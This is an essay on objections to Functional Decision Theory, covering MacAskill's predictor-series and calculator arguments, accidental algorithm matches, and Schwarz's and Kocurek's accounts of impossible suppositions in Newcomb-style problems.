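A model may learn an agent's full rule for choosing, only that she takes one box, or something in between that captures part of the rule. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill bases two further objections to FDT on the difficulty of sorting such cases. He argues that FDT must draw a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes where no such line exists. He also argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. If he is right about the second point, FDT may not give a definite answer even when the predictor runs a full simulation.

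### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill starts with a physical state, S, that works like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. S affects both whether people tend to take one box and whether there is money in the opaque box. Nobody is predicting anything, so an FDT agent treats the correlation as merely statistical and takes both boxes.

Next he adds an onlooker, who examines S and puts the money in the box if she sees that S will cause the agent to take one box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would now recommend one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. Yet S still determines both the agent's choice and whether the money is in the box, and the onlooker only passes on its influence. He then imagines onlookers who understand only part of what they are doing, or none of it. FDT's advice would have to change at some level of the onlooker's understanding.

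In another series of cases, without an onlooker, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Under FDT, a tiny physical change to S would at some point make one-boxing right instead of two-boxing. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

Vaniver replied that decisions often change abruptly. If the more expensive of two hotels keeps lowering its price by tiny amounts, a traveller will at some point switch to it. Demski made the same point with an act worth 0.999 and another worth 1. Any theory that recommends the best option will switch its recommendation when a small change makes a different option best.

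This comparison works only if the values of the options change gradually. When the traveller switches hotels, the two are almost equally good, so the exact switching point matters very little. FDT's switch would be just as harmless if dependence grew gradually along the series. If the chance that the money varies with the agent's decision function rises from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the advice changes, but the advantage of one-boxing rises only from −$100 to $100.

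But suppose a single step raises the dependence, p1 − p2, from 0 to 0.98, its value in the standard problem. The advantage of one-boxing then jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000, and the hotels don't help explain a jump like that.

Demski also pointed out that CDT allows such jumps, because a tiny physical change can make a large difference to what causes what. Even a tiny gap between a wire and its terminal can stop a switch from lighting a lamp. An agent who will win a prize if the lamp lights has a reason to flip the switch only if the wire touches the terminal, and nobody thinks this counts against CDT.

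But in the lamp example, anyone can see the effect of the change. In MacAskill's series, S could be right about the same people at every step, with the same money in the same boxes. His deeper complaint is that FDT's advice would change because of something that shouldn't matter.

One defender of FDT answered that MacAskill had misidentified what matters to the theory, which is whether the prediction and the choice depend on the same function. Whether an agent is making the predictions, and how much S resembles an agent, make no difference. If the onlooker merely reads S, the prediction and the choice don't depend on the same function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes before and after she arrives.

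That seems right if the onlooker follows a simple rule, such as filling the box whenever S is above a certain level. It is less clearly right if she works out what S will lead the agent to do. Suppose she reasons that S gives the agent certain preferences, and that someone with those preferences who decides as this agent does will take one box. Although she examined only S, her forecast would have been different if the agent's function had returned something else.

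The person who fills the box doesn't have to understand any of this. A psychologist could do the reasoning for every level of S and write the results on a chart for a clerk. The clerk would be like Yudkowsky and Soares's scribe, who copies a calculator's display. What he puts in the box would depend on the agent's function because the chart does. So even if there is a line between dependence and mere correlation, where it falls doesn't depend on how sophisticated the person filling the box is.

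Under the July 2026 variant of FDT, which relies on mappings, the advice can change more than once along such a series. The agent usually takes both boxes against a shrewd human judge but takes one against an exact simulator. If she then becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both when real, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

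Whether these replies meet the deeper complaint depends on why someone takes one box. If she does so because the forecasts are accurate, differences in method won't matter to her as long as the accuracy stays the same. They won't matter to a CDT agent either. An FDT supporter can answer that if people had decided differently, the psychologist would have written a different chart, while the original S would have filled the same boxes. That difference is real, but it concerns only what would have happened, and it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think such dependence is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

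### Two predictors that make the same mistakes

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes this complaint using two predictors whose forecasts always agree. One checks whether the agent has a gene that usually goes with two-boxing. The other simulates her, but the simulation is wrong about exactly those people whose choice doesn't fit their gene. Bentham's Bulldog thinks FDT recommends taking two boxes if the predictor uses the gene test and one if it uses the simulation, and objects that it shouldn't matter which of two perfectly correlated methods a predictor uses.

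Some readers replied that FDT recommends two boxes in both cases. Suppose the agent has the gene. If she takes both boxes, the simulation correctly predicted that she would. If she takes one, she is an exception to the usual pattern, and the simulation wrongly predicted that she would take both. Her decision affects whether the prediction is correct but doesn't change it. The prediction depends on her gene, even though the predictor may call the process a simulation.

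This reply assumes that the predictors' errors would match no matter what she decided, but they might match only in the record so far. Suppose each predictor has judged the same 1,000 people and been wrong about the same 10. If everyone with the gene had decided to take one box, the gene test would still have left their boxes empty, while a working simulation would have filled them. FDT can then recommend different choices when facing the two predictors, much as a CDT agent can care which of two switches she flips when only one controls the lamp, even if both have always been in the same position.

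But an agent should doubt that the match is a coincidence. If the two predictors' errors were independent, the chance that both would pick the same 10 people from 1,000 would be about 1 in 2.6 × 10^23. She should suspect that the simulation is somehow reading the gene. Even so, an FDT agent would take one box if she thought there was more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulation responded perfectly to her decision.

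The case is harder for FDT if neither of these explanations holds. Suppose the gene determines how people deliberate, the simulation reproduces their deliberation perfectly, and the 10 errors occurred because people accidentally reached for the wrong box. The methods now agree for a good reason, but only the simulation depends on anyone's decision function, so FDT recommends different choices depending on which method the predictor uses.

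But the two methods couldn't keep agreeing about people who follow FDT. Facing the simulator, these people would all conclude that they should take one box, whether or not they had the gene. The simulation would predict this, but the gene test would still predict that those with the gene take both. The two methods can agree only if the gene determines what people conclude. An FDT agent with the gene therefore has reason to think that the test's record with people who decide differently from her is a poor guide to how accurate it would be for her.

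### The calculator that reverses its signs

MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a system is running. He begins with two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country. The foreign one is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336.

If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it is running a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators are running the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, with no deeper fact about which description is correct. He infers that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how we interpret its symbols, so FDT recommends taking one box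 on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replied that this is only a matter of relabelling. Suppose the simulation of the agent works in French and returns "une boîte" or "deux boîtes". She has to compare a world where she answers "one box" and the simulation answers "une boîte" with a world where they answer "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". She and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences, which would matter in some problems, don't affect what is in the box. Another defender of FDT thought the calculators run different algorithms but depend on the same sum, because the foreign one does the same calculation and then takes an extra step.

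These two replies differ on whether the algorithms are the same, but FDT's advice is the same whichever is right. The predictor fills the box if the simulation ends in a certain physical state. The agent needs to know only whether the simulation would have ended in a different state if her function had returned something else. Suppose the simulation prints "2" when she would take one box. If the predictor understands this notation, it fills the box when it sees "2", so she should take one box. If it misreads the notation, it fills the box exactly when she would take both, so she should take both and collect $1,001,000. In either case, what she should do depends on how the predictor reacts to the printout, not on how we interpret the symbol.

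### Does the economy run your algorithm?

Relabelling can also make too many systems count as running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill points out that most accounts of computation pair a system's physical states with an algorithm's states, and that many pairings are usually possible. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined her function returning something different. The change in the economy could easily matter more than the contents of a box, although the economy clearly has nothing to do with her choice.

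Accidental matches are easy to find if we test only a few cases. Suppose we list an agent's choices in 20 problems with two options each, and look for economic statistics that rose and fell in the same pattern. If a rise may stand for either option, a random series has a 1 in 524,288 chance of matching, so we would expect about 19 matches among ten million random series. But each of these has only an even chance of matching her choice in a twenty-first problem, so further tests would soon eliminate nearly all of them.

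MacAskill's example is harder to rule out because he supposes that the structures really are the same. A stricter account of computation would at least make this very unlikely. According to the philosopher David Chalmers, a system runs a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and it would make the right transitions from every possible state, including states it never enters. One supporter of theories like FDT argued that, by this standard, the economy would have to contain something close to a full simulation of a human brain to run the agent's algorithm. If it did, he was willing to accept that the agent's decision would slightly influence the economy.

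The 2026 variant of FDT avoids the problem in practice, because its agent considers only mappings that she can find and benefit from, and nobody has proposed one between a person's brain and the economy. This is a sensible way to choose which possibilities are worth an agent's time, but it doesn't settle whether the economy would depend on her decision if an undiscovered mapping existed.

Demski agreed with MacAskill that a successful account of FDT's counterfactuals must not make the economy change with the agent's decision. He called such accidental matches one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. But he thought other questions also require a fact about which computations are taking place. For example, if suffering depends on which computation an organism's brain is running, then without such a fact there would be no fact about whether the organism is suffering.

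By this argument, people who think minds are computations share FDT's problem, but MacAskill can deny that minds are computations. Demski also suggested that FDT's counterfactuals might be subjective, as many people think probabilities are, so two reasonable agents could disagree about them. He admitted that adding another source of indeterminacy to decision theory would still make things worse.

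FDT's supporters would find it hard to exclude the economy without also excluding cases they want to keep. They can't require a shared history, because Yudkowsky and Soares's alien calculator shares no relevant history with the one on Earth. They could require some explanation of why the two systems match. The aliens built their calculator to add, and the predictor built its simulation to behave like the agent, but nothing explains the match with the economy. However, this requirement would also exclude an atom-for-atom duplicate of the agent that came into existence by chance, even though the duplicate would serve as well as any other twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

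Bentham's Bulldog describes a related puzzle in which an agent's choice seems to determine whether someone else shares her algorithm. She plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her up to that moment, and he defects. If she defects too, they are running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. But if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should have defected.

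This reasoning lets the other person's choice vary with hers when she considers defecting, but holds it fixed when she considers cooperating. If the two compute the same function, an FDT agent who imagines it returning "cooperate" must imagine both of them cooperating. If people who are identical in every respect can still choose differently, chance must play some part, and their choices are less closely linked. Bentham's Bulldog asks which act she has most reason to choose given all the facts, whether or not she knows them. FDT does have trouble with that question, because one of those facts is what her function returns.

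### Five ways for a sum to be wrong

Even if we could establish that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, she would still have to imagine it returning something that it doesn't return. MacAskill compared this to imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, which he thought would take us to a world without atoms. The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that the supposition is also ambiguous, by listing five ways to understand it:

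1. The symbols keep their meanings and the sum is simply wrong. Subtracting 1048 from both sides, we find that 6288 is not equal to 6288, and no number is equal to itself.
2. Addition works normally except when someone adds 6288 and 1048. It then matters how we group numbers when adding three of them.
3. The plus sign stands for some other operation, such as subtraction.
4. The numeral "1048" names a different number.
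5. The numeral on the right is in base 16, where "7336" means 29,494.

We can ask the same question about a decision function. It might make an exception for this one problem or work differently throughout, or "FDT" might refer to some other theory.

How we imagine an algorithm's output being different can decide whether a similar but not identical system changes too. Suppose one calculator adds 6288 and 1048 directly, while another adds 1000 to 6288 to get 7288 and then adds 48. If we imagine that addition has a single exception, for 6288 and 1048, the first calculator no longer displays 7336, but the second still does because it never adds those two numbers together. If we instead imagine that the plus sign means subtraction in both machines, both displays change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that calculators of different designs subjunctively depend on the same sum, but we get that result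 only if we choose the right way to imagine the sum being wrong. The same difficulty arises with a predictor who reaches the agent's conclusion through different steps.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* offers a speculative way to avoid impossible worlds. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including 0 = 1. The agent could look for such contradictions, discard any supposition that leads to one, and keep the recommendation that remains. According to the post itself, this probably won't work. One reason for doubt is that she has to compare the payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing to find out what FDT recommends, and she can't do that if she has discarded one of them.

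### Supposing that you were a different kind of agent

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, though the editors rejected the paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he asked why FDT should involve impossible suppositions, and suggested that an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents are possible, so the supposition isn't contradictory. Some of them may not follow FDT, but Schwarz didn't see why that would matter.

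He had several worries about the impossible version. One was that anything follows from a contradiction, so an FDT agent who reasoned as mathematicians do would conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square.

Her probabilities would also become incoherent. Presumably she would remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that her supposition is false. She would then be certain of both the axioms and a supposition they contradict, which the laws of probability don't allow. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved for CDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

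Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT also relies on impossible scenarios, because a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He thinks that a CDT agent who imagines taking one box can also imagine her function returning "one box", and that she differs from an FDT agent because she keeps the prediction fixed.

Schwarz also worried about how much else an agent has to imagine being different when she supposes that FDT gives a different recommendation, since that supposition concerns everyone who follows FDT, at any time. In his example, an agent knows that having children would make her miserable, but she has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore seems to tell her to have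 children, and FDT agents in this situation live much worse lives than CDT agents.

She would avoid this result by supposing only that she herself is the kind of agent who doesn't have children, because that changes nothing about her father. An FDT supporter could also say that her father's situation differed from hers, or that he was not running her algorithm. Either claim would need the theory of similar algorithms that FDT still lacks.

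### When does the supposition become impossible?

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek explains how a supposition about an agent's algorithm can be either possible or impossible, depending on how it is read. A simpler example is the claim that the number of planets could have been seven. This is true if "the number of planets" refers to however many there would have been, because the solar system could have had one planet fewer. But if the phrase refers to eight, the number there actually are, the claim is false, because eight couldn't have been seven.

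"The agent's decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. On the de dicto reading, it means whichever algorithm she would have had, so it could have returned "both boxes", because she could have had a different algorithm. On the de re reading, it means the particular function she actually has, which couldn't have returned anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares use the de re reading when they state FDT.

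Kocurek, who prefers CDT, argues that FDT can usually manage with the de dicto reading. It still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It also recommends staying put in Death in Damascus, where fleeing costs the agent a night's sleep. The readings come to the same thing only for an agent who is certain that she would have the same function whatever it returned. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. If δ is the function that she actually has, and *d* is whatever function she has in the situation that she is imagining, the condition is

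P(d = δ, supposing that d returns *a*) = P(d = δ, supposing that δ returns *a*) = 1.

People rarely meet the condition, because they don't know exactly how they make decisions. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. An AI system that can read its own source code might also meet it, and Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT partly with such systems in mind.

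For everyone else, the de dicto reading makes similar but imperfect predictors much easier to handle. The agent asks whether the predictor would have made a different forecast if she had been someone who decides differently. A friend who formed a rough impression of her over years of watching her would probably have formed a different one in that case. We don't need to say how closely that impression resembles her algorithm, or whether the friend runs anything like it. Kocurek requires only that the predictor has some reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves.

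The de dicto reading also has problems. The agent needs to specify why she would have been different. If people who take one box usually lack a certain gene, then perhaps she would have lacked it too, and a predictor who reads the gene would have filled her box. To get FDT's usual advice, she has to imagine deciding differently with the same genes and upbringing. A predictor who relies on nationality then makes the same forecast whichever decision she imagines, so she takes both boxes, as MacAskill said she would.

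She may also lose her reason to cooperate with a distant twin. If she had been a different kind of agent, a twin in another galaxy would presumably still have decided as he does now. Kocurek tests the de dicto reading on three problems, none of which is the twin prisoner's dilemma. She could suppose instead that she and her twin both decide differently, but that brings back the question of who counts as a twin.

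Agents who know their own function can't avoid impossible suppositions in this way, but Kocurek thinks they can make sense of them as changes of interpretation. To suppose that a false sum is true, an agent imagines that some of its symbols mean something else, then asks what else would be true on that interpretation. This also helps with Schwarz's worry about probabilities. While supposing something impossible, the agent may use "not" in an unusual way and be certain of a sentence that reads "A and not A". A theorist describing her beliefs can still use "not" in the ordinary way, and the probabilities the theorist assigns will still obey the usual laws.

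Kocurek doesn't present this as a complete theory, because context has to determine which interpretations are reasonable. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, reinterpreting both copies together is natural. If it runs a program that is only similar, we could reinterpret both programs or only hers, much as we could change addition in both calculators or in just one.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT has no answer to Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. That is too strong if the predictor learned about the agent by observing her, because the de dicto reading then gives an answer without any impossible worlds. The criticism is fairer when two similar agents have had no contact. Bentham's Bulldog's examples include a person's brother and two successive versions of the same AI model. Neither Kocurek's account nor anything in Yudkowsky and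 Soares settles whether one such agent would choose differently if the other's function gave a different output.
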